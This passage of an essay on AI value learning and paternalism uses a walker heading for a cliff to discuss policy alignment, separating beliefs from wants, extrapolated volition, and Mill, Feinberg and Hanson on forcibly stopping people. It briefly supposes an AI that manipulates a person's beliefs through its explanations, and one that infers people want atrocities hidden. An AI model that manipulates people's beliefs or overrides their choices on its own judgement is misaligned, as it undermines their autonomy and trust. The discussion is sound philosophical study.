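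Shah raised a more serious worry about explanations. An AI could propose a plan its owner dislikes, explain it, and carry it out once the owner approves. But the explanation changes the owner's beliefs, so the AI is then acting on beliefs it can manipulate. Pointing out the edge to the walker would change their beliefs, but so would hypnotising them.

Policy alignment can distinguish showing the walker the cliff from hypnotizing them if it judges each by the beliefs the walker has beforehand. Most people would want to be shown a cliff and wouldn't want to be hypnotized. Demski similarly requires that a person like being told the answers and not feel that it violates their autonomy. This condition even rules out the useful lie about the bull in many cases, because a walker who distrusts the helper's opinion about cliffs is unlikely to approve of a lie based on that opinion.

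But someone must still choose which earlier beliefs to use. If the helper uses the beliefs the walker had when they left home, it will ignore anything they have honestly learned since. If it uses their beliefs from a minute ago, it could mislead them a little at a time, with each small change making the next more acceptable.

### Whether a person's prior deserves to be kept

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory and suggested the name "policy alignment", raised a more basic doubt in a comment on the post, which was that his own prior might contain nothing he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically. He was very confused about what his prior should be, and would happily change it if someone gave him correct solutions to various philosophical problems. Whose probabilities an AI should use depended, he thought, on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective,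 such as how real each possible world is, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, the AI should perhaps use that person's.

The walker's estimate of 0.0001 surely doesn't measure how much they care, since they would drop it as soon as they saw the edge and wouldn't feel they had lost anything. Dai's doubt therefore applies more strongly to everyday beliefs about paths than to the deep assumptions in Demski's examples.

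Demski replied that someone as confused as Dai describes already expects philosophical arguments to change their mind. An AI acting on that person's beliefs would therefore change its behaviour when such arguments turned up, and might put a lot of computing power into looking for them. Similarly, a walker who knows they are bad at probability should, by their own beliefs, want help with the calculation.

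But Demski also said that he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, and he does not fully accept that theory. He saw no more reason to permanently fix a person's current beliefs than those of a reasoning program stopped partway through its work. He suspected there was more to say about how far one set of beliefs trusts another. He still works on this subject, and *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes his research question as when one reasoner with limited abilities should come to trust another.

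### Using the AI's beliefs and asking first

One commenter on the post proposed a compromise. If forced to choose a design immediately, the commenter would have an AI pursue people's values using its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from what it would do under policy alignment. The commenter also expected that cases where policy alignment goes intuitively wrong would be easy to find. Demski agreed that such cases exist, but thought they would be harder to find than cases against value learning. He said one can prove that policy alignment does what a person would want if that person has coherent beliefs and values.

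The compromise works well for the lottery, where the AI can ask before the shop closes. It would also detect the disagreement in the cliff case, since the helper, who is 99 per cent sure the cliff is there, values walking on at about −990, while the walker values it at +0.9. But it gives no guidance when there is no time to ask, as in both the cliff case and Demski's standoff.

At the cliff, though, a helper can make time by holding the walker back for a few minutes and showing them the edge. Even a walker who gives warnings no weight has some reason to want this, because by their own estimate, finding out for certain where the path leads is worth a tenth as much as getting home. A helper who goes entirely by the walker's beliefs should therefore still take their arm, unless the walker would mind the delay or being held more than that. Only a walker who is certain that there is no cliff,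 or who wouldn't believe their own eyes, would expect to gain nothing from stopping to look.

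## When beliefs and wants cannot be told apart

To work out what the walker would want if they knew about the cliff, a helper imagines correcting the walker's false belief without changing their wants. This assumes that the helper can tell the walker's beliefs from their wants. Someone walking towards the edge might think the path is safe, or might not much mind falling, and they would look the same to the helper in either case.

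### What footsteps reveal

Two walkers each value getting home at +1 and stopping at 0. The first puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001 and counts a fall as a loss of 1000, so walking on is worth about +0.9. The second puts the chance at 0.1 and counts a fall as a loss of 1, so walking on is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or +0.8. Both walk on. In general, a person who values getting home and stopping this way walks on whenever the odds of a cliff, multiplied by the loss from falling, are less than 1. The product is about 0.10 for the first walker and 0.11 for the second.

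The difference matters once the helper corrects the walkers' beliefs. If both walkers reasoned correctly from the notice, they would put the chance at 0.2. Walking on would then be worth −199.2 to the first and +0.6 to the second, so a helper who goes by the beliefs the evidence supports should stop only the first.

Observing more choices might help separate beliefs from wants, and economists have traditionally used bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if there is a cliff than if a coin lands heads presumably thinks the cliff is more likely. But the prize is worthless to someone who has just walked off a cliff, so the walker might refuse the bet even if they thought a cliff quite likely. Economists call this *state-dependent utility* because the value of the prize depends on how the world turns out. Tsakas (2023) explains that bets identify someone's beliefs only with an assumption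 about their utility function, which the bets don't supply.

Tsakas's remedy is to ask about a proxy, something that makes no difference to the person once they know the fact that matters. Here the proxy could be gulls. Suppose the walker thinks that gulls nest beside 90 per cent of paths that end at cliffs and 10 per cent of other paths, and puts the chance of gulls beside this path at 0.18. Then they must put the chance of a cliff at 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. This calculation works only if the walker's beliefs about gulls and cliffs are consistent, and they may well not be, since the walker has just misused a notice.

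Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution to the problem of telling beliefs and wants apart needs preferences that extend beyond choices. For example, the walker could tell us whether they would rather learn that there is a cliff ahead or that they have lost their wallet, even though nobody can offer them that choice. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that the problem can be solved even for people who cannot influence how the uncertainty turns out, such as the walker, who cannot change where the path ends.

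### The same preferences with different beliefs

Even if we know all of a perfectly rational person's preferences, we may not be able to tell their beliefs from their wants. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, such as "I walk on and there is a cliff". An act is a proposition that the person can make true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition holds.

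In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that some set of probabilities and utilities will represent such a ranking if it meets certain conditions. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. It must place "A or B" between A and B when A and B can't both be true. And when two incompatible propositions are equally desirable, we can test whether they are equally likely by joining each to the same third proposition and checking whether the results are still equally desirable. The test must give the same answer whichever third proposition we use.

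Bolker's theorem doesn't guarantee that only one set of probabilities will fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, two probability functions can represent the same preferences and still disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the exact rule. Write Pr for a proposition's probability, *U* for its utility and *W* for the two multiplied together. Then the following probabilities and products represent the same preferences:

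Pr′ = *d* Pr + *c* *W* and *W*′ = *b* Pr + *a* *W*, so that *U*′ = (*aU* + *b*) / (*cU* + *d*),

provided that *ad* − *bc* is above zero, every possible proposition keeps a positive probability, and the probabilities still add up to 1.

In his forum post *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski draws each proposition as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and *W* on the vertical axis. He credits the picture to Scott Garrabrant, who built on an observation by Vladimir Nesov. Rotating the whole picture changes every probability and utility but not the preferences. Demski calls this change *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*.

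The first walker's preferences are an extreme example of this. Suppose the walker is equally likely to walk on or stop before deciding. Setting *a* to about 0.646, *b* to 0, *c* to about −0.644 and *d* to about 1.290 gives the second column of figures.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home | +1 | +1 |
| Falling | −1000 | −1 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a cliff if they walk on | 0.0001 | About 0.09 |
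| Chance of a cliff if they stop | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Value of walking on | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Someone who dreads a fall but thinks it very unlikely therefore has the same preferences about everything on this list as someone who thinks a fall fairly likely but hardly minds it.

In the second description, oddly, the walker's own choice becomes evidence about the path. Demski found the same thing when he rotated an example about a left path and a right path, and called it a "counterintuitive fact". One commenter objected that the rotation fails to respect the beliefs of someone who thinks their choice is no evidence about which world they are in. This seems right about ordinary walkers, who don't think setting off makes a cliff more likely. But the objection relies on knowing something about the walker's beliefs that we couldn't learn from the ranking alone.

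Knowing more about what the walker wants would also help. The second description would give a negative probability to anything the walker valued at more than about +2, so it can't describe a walker who values getting home to a sick child at +500. If a person's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only one set of probabilities fits their preferences.

An earlier theory by the statistician Leonard Savage yields unique probabilities for everyone who satisfies its axioms, but it needs far more preferences. People must rank every way of pairing outcomes with states of the world, including pairings that make no sense. A walker would have to rank an act that results in falling off the cliff when the path has no cliff. James Joyce prefers to add conditions on people's judgements about which things are more likely than others, and Richard Bradley also gets unique probabilities by including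 preferences about conditional statements.

How much the rotation should worry a helper depends on what beliefs are. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) contrasts constructivists, who think probabilities only represent patterns in someone's preferences, with realists, who think they represent something psychological that helps cause those preferences. If constructivists are right, there may be no fact about which column describes the walker. The original story supports realism, because the walker's bad calculation happened in their head whether or not anyone could infer it from their choices.

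If a helper had only the preferences, though, correcting the chance of a cliff to 0.2 would give opposite verdicts under the two descriptions, just as it did for the two walkers. But if the helper knows the cliff is there, they should stop the walker under either description, because rotation never changes the order of the outcomes and falling is always worse than stopping. The helper needs to know how much worse a fall would be only when they are unsure whether there is a cliff.

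### Walkers who make mistakes

So far both walkers have chosen sensibly given their beliefs and wants. Real people make mistakes, which makes their wants much harder to infer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts. A *reward function* scores how much the person wants each thing, and a *planner* turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who knows what the person would do in every situation looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

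Any reward function, or set of wants, can fit a person's observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores those wants and produces the behaviour anyway. Suppose the walker strides along the path but would leap back from an edge they could see. The sensible reading is that they want to get home and have misjudged the path. But they might want nothing at all and be acting out of habit. They might want to make exactly the movements they make, in which case they are succeeding perfectly. Or they might want to fall off a cliff but always do whatever serves that aim least. On this last reading, leaping back would be a mistake, and a helper who wanted to give them what they want would push them off.

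A helper can't be sure of avoiding a large loss by being cautious, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, the loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Describing the walker as acting from habit takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. We can also describe the walker as longing to fall by adding two minus signs to the sensible description, one on the wants and one on the planning. So choosing the simplest description favours some absurd readings, and it doesn't let us distinguish a wish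 to live from a wish to die.

They also conjecture that the sensible reading is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each of a person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, but the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so knowing that the bias exists isn't enough. Cultures also differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and in one experiment people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The measure of complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading was the single symbol 0, although they would need to know that reading already to design the language.

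In a discussion of Demski's later work on this problem, a critic replied that nobody contains a part that wants to avoid ice cream but eats some by mistake. The critic said such a part would simply want ice cream, because goals and rationality aren't entirely separate in people. This is a good description of people, but it is also an assumption about them, and the mathematics shows only that we need some such assumption. Demski and the critic eventually agreed that they had mostly been arguing about words.

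People infer one another's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In the cliff case, we assume that most people want to live, that leaping back from an edge shows what someone wants, and that people misjudge hidden dangers more often than visible ones. A machine would have to be given these assumptions or learn them, even though they seem obvious to us.

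Their example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob, shows how much such assumptions can affect what we infer about a person's wants. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he probably has the four tens. She wants to win the hand in the first case and lose it in the second, but her beliefs make calling the right move in both.

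We could tell the two Alices apart by looking at how each decides. If the process that leads Alice to call uses her cards and ignores Bob's face, she wants the money. But an observer who examined her brain would still have to know which part of it represented the cards. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would already be making many assumptions in interpreting her behavior.

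AI researchers commonly assume *noisy rationality*, the idea that people usually choose better options over worse ones and make mistakes at random. This assumption works badly when people repeat the same mistake. If someone passes the notice on a hundred evenings, makes the same bad calculation each time and takes a path that happens to be safe, they would seem not to mind cliffs. Other researchers have therefore modeled specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead, and inferred them together with people's preferences.

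*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result as the claim that a planner and a reward function together contain strictly more information than the behaviour they produce. The paper then assumes that anyone who knew both a person's irrationalities and their behaviour could deduce their preferences. That is plausible for someone who misuses statistics in a known way, since we can work out what they would have done with the right figure. But it can't hold for every planner, because if a walker acts purely from habit, we learn nothing about what they want by knowing that.

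### Ghosts, depression and other things people care about

Even a helper who could read a person's beliefs and wants directly might find them hard to separate, because people describe what they want in terms of what they believe exists. Broome gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad they think a swim with cramp would be depends on how likely they think they are to drown. Broome thinks this chain may end at complete descriptions of a possible world, but no ordinary want is that specific. The second walker's loss of only 1 could likewise depend on a belief, perhaps that cliffs around here are three feet high.

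The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more generally in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are mostly functions of *latent variables* in people's models of the world. These are things people infer and don't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A person's eyes receive light, for example, and the person infers a tree from it. People care about the real state of these things, not just their own estimates of it. Someone who wants their friends to be happy doesn't want an AI to trick them into thinking their friends are happy.

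An AI that cannot tell beliefs from wants could go badly wrong by asking people what they prefer. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When a picture does show mass graves, they rank that world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to be kept out of the news. Behaviour is no better guide to such wants, because a person may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

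Some things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy that person. A helper who uses the person's model of the world will make bad predictions because the model is wrong, but a better model has no ghosts in it, so the want doesn't apply to anything. Wentworth doesn't think every want has this problem. Even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice that trees resemble each other and that examining one teaches you about the rest, so "tree" refers to something that both the alien and humans can identify.

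In a follow-up, Demski pointed out that the ghost example needs more detail before it poses a problem. If ghosts don't exist, none of them are unhappy, and the helper can work on something else. He therefore imagined a society in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and cites the ghosts' wishes as the reason to be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Even this needn't be a problem, because people who lose a belief usually have some idea of how to go on without it, and an AI that understood them well could predict what they would then want. One commenter thought that most of a person's values, such as protecting their family, would stay much the same.

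In the hard version, people who learned the truth wouldn't know what to do with themselves. They would eventually settle on something, and an AI might predict exactly what, but they wouldn't now trust that reaction. They might decide that honesty no longer mattered, or become honest for some new reason, and they would want to think carefully about which of these was good reasoning and which was only shock. Demski says that they need philosophical help to work out how to update. Predicting what they would end up wanting isn't enough, although it is all the helper needs to do in the cliff case.

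People's behaviour doesn't show whether they are acting on a belief or a want either. Another commenter observed that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also be doing it to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, perhaps the helper should still buy the incense, depending on how much each motive matters.

Demski's other example, depression, is closer to ordinary life. He says many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single underlying condition. Suppose people couldn't grasp this, and an AI understood every link between the problems but had no concept of depression. The people want it to cure depression. It shouldn't just convince them that depression is gone, and if it adopted their cruder picture, it would give them poor treatment. Wentworth suggests finding the best translation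 between the two pictures. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, and would want an AI to notice this instead of using the least bad one.

Demski proposes instead that an AI should pursue people's values using models that those people believe track what they care about. For example, the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is doesn't have to match that person's own estimate. The person only has to believe that the AI's estimate tracks the truth, and may believe that it does so better than their own. Demski describes a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in psychology who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most of us would trust this person's judgement of our depression above our own, even without understanding the theory.

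Policy alignment relied on the person's beliefs about whom to trust on matters of fact, and the proposal extends this idea to concepts. The proposal handles depression well, because the patient can see that the treatments work. It works less well for people who honour their ancestors' ghosts. They may believe that a medium tracks the ghosts' moods much better than any AI that has no ghosts in its model, so an AI that followed the proposal strictly might have to consult the medium. To avoid this, the AI would need to rely on what these people would think about mediums after reflection, but they don't trust themselves to reflect well on a world without ghosts.

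Suppose someone who believes in ancestral ghosts is taking an offering to a shrine, and the path ends at a cliff. The helper should still stop them. The walker's belief about the path is separate from their belief about the ancestors, so the helper can correct the first without having any opinion about ghosts. The walker will then look for another way to the shrine.

### A person built around a false belief

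For some people, a false belief is involved in nearly everything they care about. In an online discussion of CEV, one participant gave the example of the creator of Time Cube, a website which taught that each day is really four days at once. The participant said that probably not much of him would be left without his false beliefs. His identity and values were so entangled with them that there was no principled way to separate the two, and so no correct extrapolation of him. On this view, CEV works for a person only to the extent that their beliefs and desires can be separated.

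An earlier critic had made a similar argument about everyone. Most human goals contain beliefs, and when we remove those beliefs we find other goals that contain beliefs too, until only biological drives remain, which animals also have. When someone we love dies, we grieve for their memories, hopes and opinions, including the mistaken ones, rather than for drives that an identical twin might share. An AI that replaced all these with its own beliefs would have discarded the person it was supposed to help, so the critic thought CEV needed a clear line between beliefs to replace and beliefs to keep.

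This objection overstates the problem, because CEV doesn't have to remove true beliefs. The memory of a friend's kindness is true, so better information wouldn't change it. The objection applies only to false beliefs that a large part of someone's life depends on, and the critic is right that some people have these.

Another participant doubted that anyone could know what would be left of the Time Cube author. Nobody yet has the concepts to specify a procedure for extrapolating people, so nobody can say what the result would be. It may also be a mistake to look for the line between beliefs and desires inside the person. Engineers can calculate how a car will crumple without being able to give "the yield strength of a car", because a car has many parts and yield strength makes sense only for a material. Similarly, there might be a simple way to improve a very detailed description of a person,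 even if the description doesn't divide neatly into beliefs and desires.

The first participant accepted that his prediction was very uncertain, and suggested that the solution might resemble medicine, which has many treatments that work but no single theory behind them. *A test for those who propose to "extract" or "extrapolate" our preferences* was more sceptical. It argued that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, that ascribing them to anyone always requires interpretation, and that extrapolating them already depends on some set of values. If so, a better procedure won't discover the correct version of the Time Cube author, because the choice of procedure would partly determine who he became.

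The doubt about premature predictions is fair, but it doesn't show that there is a unique answer. A man who gave up the theory he had built his life around might become a physics teacher, join a church or miss the theory for the rest of his life, depending on who told him it was wrong and how. These later selves would want different things, and it is hard to see what fact would make one of them the right guide to his wishes now. Still, all of them would presumably want him to have had enough to eat and not to have been mocked. A helper can act on these shared wishes without deciding which later self is the right guide. Where their wishes differ, one commenter suggested that the AI sit down and talk with such a person, which at least lets him help decide what to keep.

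The equivalent in the cliff example is a walker who believes they are a prophet and that the air will hold them up. Their friends, work and self-respect all depend on this belief, so nobody can say with confidence what they would want from life without it. But they want to walk on air and don't want to fall, so the helper has reason to catch them and can leave the question of who they would otherwise be until later.

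The original walker's case is easier still, because almost nothing else in their life depends on the path being safe. They and the helper mean the same thing by "cliff" and "home". Once they see the edge, they take another path home, and their other wants, such as wanting supper, stay the same.

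## When a mistaken belief justifies stopping someone

A helper who knows what the walker would want has a reason to help, but may have no right to use force. Grabbing the walker's arm, unlike shouting, takes away their freedom to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interference with another person, against their will, by someone who claims it will make that person better off or protect them from harm. It is unclear whether stopping the walker fits this definition, because the walker wants to take the next step but doesn't want to fall.

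### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill was one of the firmest opponents of paternalism, yet he made an exception for a case much like the cliff. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, divides Mill's principle into the claim that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, which hardly anyone disputes, and the claim that a person's own good never does. The cliff tests the second claim because the fall harms only the walker.

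In Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to cross a bridge that others have found unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, an official or anyone else may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". His reason is that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

Mill allows others to stop the man only when the danger is certain. If the bridge is merely risky, he thinks only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. He makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

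The parent with a sick child at home shows why Mill leaves risks to the person who takes them. This parent should accept a danger that someone going home to supper should not, but a helper who sees them from behind can't tell them apart, even if the helper knows everything about the path. Mill also says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, or at least endurable. But it is good evidence only if they know what they are choosing. The parent who sets off into the fog shows how much getting home matters, while the careless walker shows very little because they think they are risking almost nothing.

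Mill's argument from desire applies too widely, though, because nearly every mistake leads to something the person doesn't desire. An investor about to buy worthless shares doesn't desire to lose money, but a stranger who pinned her arms to stop her would surely be restricting her liberty. More plausibly, Mill's rescuer does restrict the man's liberty, slightly and briefly, for the sake of something the man wants much more. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes the man's ignorance as justifying a temporary restriction. Once he knows about the bridge, the rescuer no longer has that reason to hold him.

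Mill doesn't discuss what to do when the danger is uncertain and there is no time to warn. A helper is in this position if they know only what the notice says and the walker is a few steps from what may be an edge. Holding the walker long enough to warn them gives them the choice that Mill wants them to have, even though his rule that others should only warn seems to leave the helper with nothing to do. He leaves the decision to the person because the person can weigh the risk, and this walker doesn't know there is one.

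His remarks on poisons support this reading. He would allow a law requiring warning labels, because a buyer can't wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would always make poison expensive to get for legitimate uses, and sometimes impossible. Holding someone briefly is like requiring the label, and turning everyone back at the gate is like requiring the certificate.

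### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general theory around exceptions like Mill's. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that hard paternalism protects competent adults, against their will, from the harmful results of even their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that aren't voluntary enough. Feinberg accepts only soft paternalism, at least as a reason for criminal laws.

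A choice is less than fully voluntary if someone makes it under coercion, while too emotional to think clearly, carelessly, through faulty reasoning, or because of a mistake about a relevant fact. How voluntary a choice must be depends on how severe the possible harm is and whether it can be reversed. A walker who misreads a notice about puddles still chooses voluntarily enough when the result is wet socks, but the same mistake at a cliff makes the choice too involuntary, because death is the most severe harm and can't be reversed. Yudkowsky draws a similar line in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, where he accepts that saving people from the consequences of their own actions doesn't always help them, but makes an exception when those consequences are fatal.

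| Walker | What makes the choice less voluntary | Stopping them by force |
|---|---|---|
| Original walker | Mistaken fact and poor reasoning | Soft paternalism |
| Walker with the outdated map | Mistaken fact | Soft |
| Careless walker on a safe path | Poor reasoning | Soft, but pointless if the helper knows the path is safe |
| Parent who knows the risk of the edge | Nothing | Hard |
| The same parent, with a loose stone ahead | Ignorance of the stone | Soft until they know about it |
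| Parachutist | Nothing | Hard |
| Walker who wants to die because of swapped test results | Mistaken fact about their health | Soft |
| Walker drawn to the edge by an impulse they detest | The choice doesn't reflect their stable values | Soft |

Under Feinberg's test, a factual mistake is enough to justify stopping someone, even if they made it carelessly, so the test protects the walker who misread the notice as well as the one with the outdated map.

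A helper on the path often can't tell which row of the table applies. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) quotes a passage in which Feinberg also allows for this uncertainty. He permits the state to step in when conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, gives the example of a woman about to saw off her own arm. Others may stop her until she shows that she is acting voluntarily, but their role isn't to judge whether sawing it off is wise. Likewise, the helper on the footpath may stop the parachutist until they point to the parachute.

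The theory has critics on both sides. Hard antipaternalists think it is wrong to restrict a competent adult who chooses freely and harms nobody else, even if the choice rests on a mistake. Arneson thinks Feinberg dismisses them too quickly. But their view would forbid anyone to grab the original walker, who is competent and under no pressure. Few people who pictured the fall would accept that.

Arneson thinks Feinberg allows too little. A right against interference protects a person's interest in running their own life, and an interference may damage that interest greatly or hardly at all. A law requiring seat belts and a religious government that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but they aren't equally bad. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to forbid a small interference that would prevent an enormous harm. He compares this to the right not to be killed. Shooting someone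 who has fallen from a tall building and will hit the ground in two seconds violates that right, but takes almost nothing from them.

The dispute matters most for a walker who wants to die and has made no mistake. Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty, taken strictly, would forbid holding this walker back, and Arneson notes that it would also forbid someone from restraining their own suicidal brother on a roof. Arneson would let the person's good outweigh this right in some such cases. Pope, who also defends hard paternalism under limits, proposes seven conditions that must all hold, the first of which is strong evidence. In practice, both sides would often hold the walker back at first and disagree only later, about whether to let go. This is because Feinberg requires the most voluntary kind of choice when death is at stake, and a bystander who has just arrived can't know that a stranger's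 choice meets that standard.

Arneson also objects to Feinberg's description of nonvoluntary choices as foreign to the person who makes them, because some people are impetuous and like being that way. A walker might have decided long ago never to read notices, knowing that this would occasionally get them into trouble, so their carelessness is partly chosen. But accepting the general dangers of not reading notices doesn't mean accepting the danger of this cliff, just as the parent accepted the usual danger of the edge but not the loose stone. A helper can still tell the walker about the cliff and leave them free to go on not reading notices.

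### Hanson's parable

The economist Robin Hanson used a parable about a man walking towards a cliff to examine paternalism by both bystanders and governments. The bystander can advise the man or grab him. In the discussion that followed, Hanson said the man was only taking a bigger risk than the bystander might think appropriate, and was not obviously trying to kill himself.

One commenter found the story confusing because it didn't separate facts from tastes. The bystander might think the man has misjudged the danger, or might agree with him about the facts but dislike what he wants. These are different reasons for grabbing someone, and they correspond closely to soft and hard paternalism. Hanson replied that he had mixed them partly on purpose. When two people have different information and slightly different preferences, the difference in information can magnify the effect of the difference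 in preferences.

His essay *A Model of Paternalism* explains how. Someone must choose how much of an activity to do, such as drinking coffee, without knowing how good or safe it is. An adviser knows, but wants them to do slightly less of it than they would choose if they knew too. The adviser is therefore tempted to exaggerate the danger. The other person expects this, so they believe only crude statements, such as "good" or "bad". Letting the adviser ban the activity makes the problem worse, because people come to expect a ban whenever the danger is serious and take a mere warning to mean that it isn't. The adviser then has to ban the activity far more often than if people were fully informed, although both sides are rational and want nearly the same thing.

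The same could happen on the footpath if helpers were slightly more cautious than walkers and often grabbed people. A walker who heard a shout but wasn't grabbed might conclude that the danger was small. Hanson also proves that if the adviser wants people to do *more* of the activity than they would choose, both sides do better on average when the adviser has no power to ban it. So a guide who thinks visitors are too timid about the hills should give up the power to close the paths, because visitors would then trust the guide's advice more.

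This mechanism has little effect in the original case because the helper and the walker both want the walker to live, and the helper gains nothing by exaggerating. But the walker may not know that. In *Explaining Paternalism*, Hanson argues that force can help only if people misjudge how much information advice contains, because someone who judged a warning correctly would act on it without being forced. He knows of no simple pattern in such misjudgements that a government could use to decide when to force people. On the path, however, a shout might fail for two plain reasons: the walker may have no time to take it in, or they may discount it as they discounted the notice.

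The bystander can misjudge things too. One commenter read Hanson as saying, in part, that people easily exaggerate their own objectivity and their access to better evidence, perhaps without meaning to. Another pointed out that if anyone may act on their own calculation of what is best for others, a sect that is sure unbelievers will go to hell has a duty to convert them by force. Requiring people to act only on good evidence doesn't help much, since members of the sect think theirs is excellent. The cliff case is different because both people can go and check whether the cliff is there.

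Hanson suspects that people often support paternalism for reasons that have little to do with information. He notes that about 1 per cent of people who climb Everest die, yet mountaineering has few regulations, while people readily support rules that limit what the poor and badly educated may do. He thinks such rules mostly raise some people's status and lower others'. This is a guess about motives and would be hard to prove, but helpers could usefully ask themselves whether they would also seize a stranger who looked confident and wealthy.

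### What each way of helping costs if the helper is wrong

The discussion of the parable also contained an argument for grabbing the man. If he knows what he is doing, grabbing him does little harm as long as the bystander lets go when he asks, but if he doesn't know, failing to grab him does a great deal of harm.

As before, getting home is worth +1 to the walker, falling is worth −1000 and stopping is worth 0. Let *e* be the chance that the helper is wrong and the path is safe. Suppose that the walker minds being held as much as losing a tenth of the benefit of getting home, so any hold costs them 0.1. The helper can do one of four things:

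- Doing nothing has an expected value of *e* × 1 + (1 − *e*) × (−1000).
- Suppose half of walkers turn back when someone shouts, whether or not there is a cliff, and the rest carry on. Shouting then has half the expected value of doing nothing.
- Holding the walker, showing them where the path leads and releasing them is worth *e* − 0.1, since the walker gets home if the path is safe and stops if it isn't.
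- Turning the walker back by force, without explanation, is worth −0.1 either way.

| | Helper wrong 1 time in 100 | Helper wrong half the time | Helper wrong 999 times in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990 | −499.5 | About 0 |
| Shout | −495 | −249.8 | About 0 |
| Hold, show and release | −0.09 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Turn back without explanation | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Holding the walker and explaining does better than silently turning them back by exactly *e*, the helper's chance of error, because an explanation lets the walker correct the helper's mistake. Holding and explaining also protects against the helper's overconfidence. If people who are 99 per cent sure of a cliff turn out to be right only half the time, we should use the middle column, where a brief hold is still the best choice.

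With these figures, a brief hold is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a cliff is above one in 10,000. That threshold would be too low if helpers stopped everyone. If one footpath in 10,000 ends at a cliff and helpers hold every walker once, the harm from 10,000 holds adds up to 1,000, which cancels out the value of the one life they save. So a helper should have a particular reason to think that this path is dangerous.

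The case for holding the walker back also depends on how far they are from the edge. If they are still a hundred yards away, the helper can shout, explain the danger, walk alongside them, and grab them later if nothing else works. Mill's condition that there be no time to warn the person matters so much because, when there is time, a warning can protect them as well as a hold would, without force.

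The helper may also be wrong about what the walker wants. For the parent in the fog, going on is worth +200. If the helper holds the parent, hears about the child and lets go, the parent loses only 0.1. If the helper silently turns the parent back, the parent loses 200 more, and the helper may believe they saved a life.

Some silent acts are different. If a helper kicks the loose stone off the path before the parent arrives, the parent loses nothing, even if the stone would have held. But silently turning people back leaves them with their false belief, and the original walker may try the path again tomorrow. Deceiving them has a further fault. In Arneson's example, someone exaggerates the risks of smoking so that Sally won't smoke. Sally might have known the true risks and still thought smoking worthwhile, so the lie replaces her view of what matters with the liar's.

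The helper must also decide when to let go. The commenter's rule was to release the man when he asks, while Feinberg would let the helper hold on until the choice proves voluntary. These rules give different results for a walker who shouts "let go" but still doesn't believe in the cliff. If the helper releases him at once, holding him has achieved no more than shouting a warning would have. A better rule is to let go as soon as the walker asks *and* can say what lies ahead.

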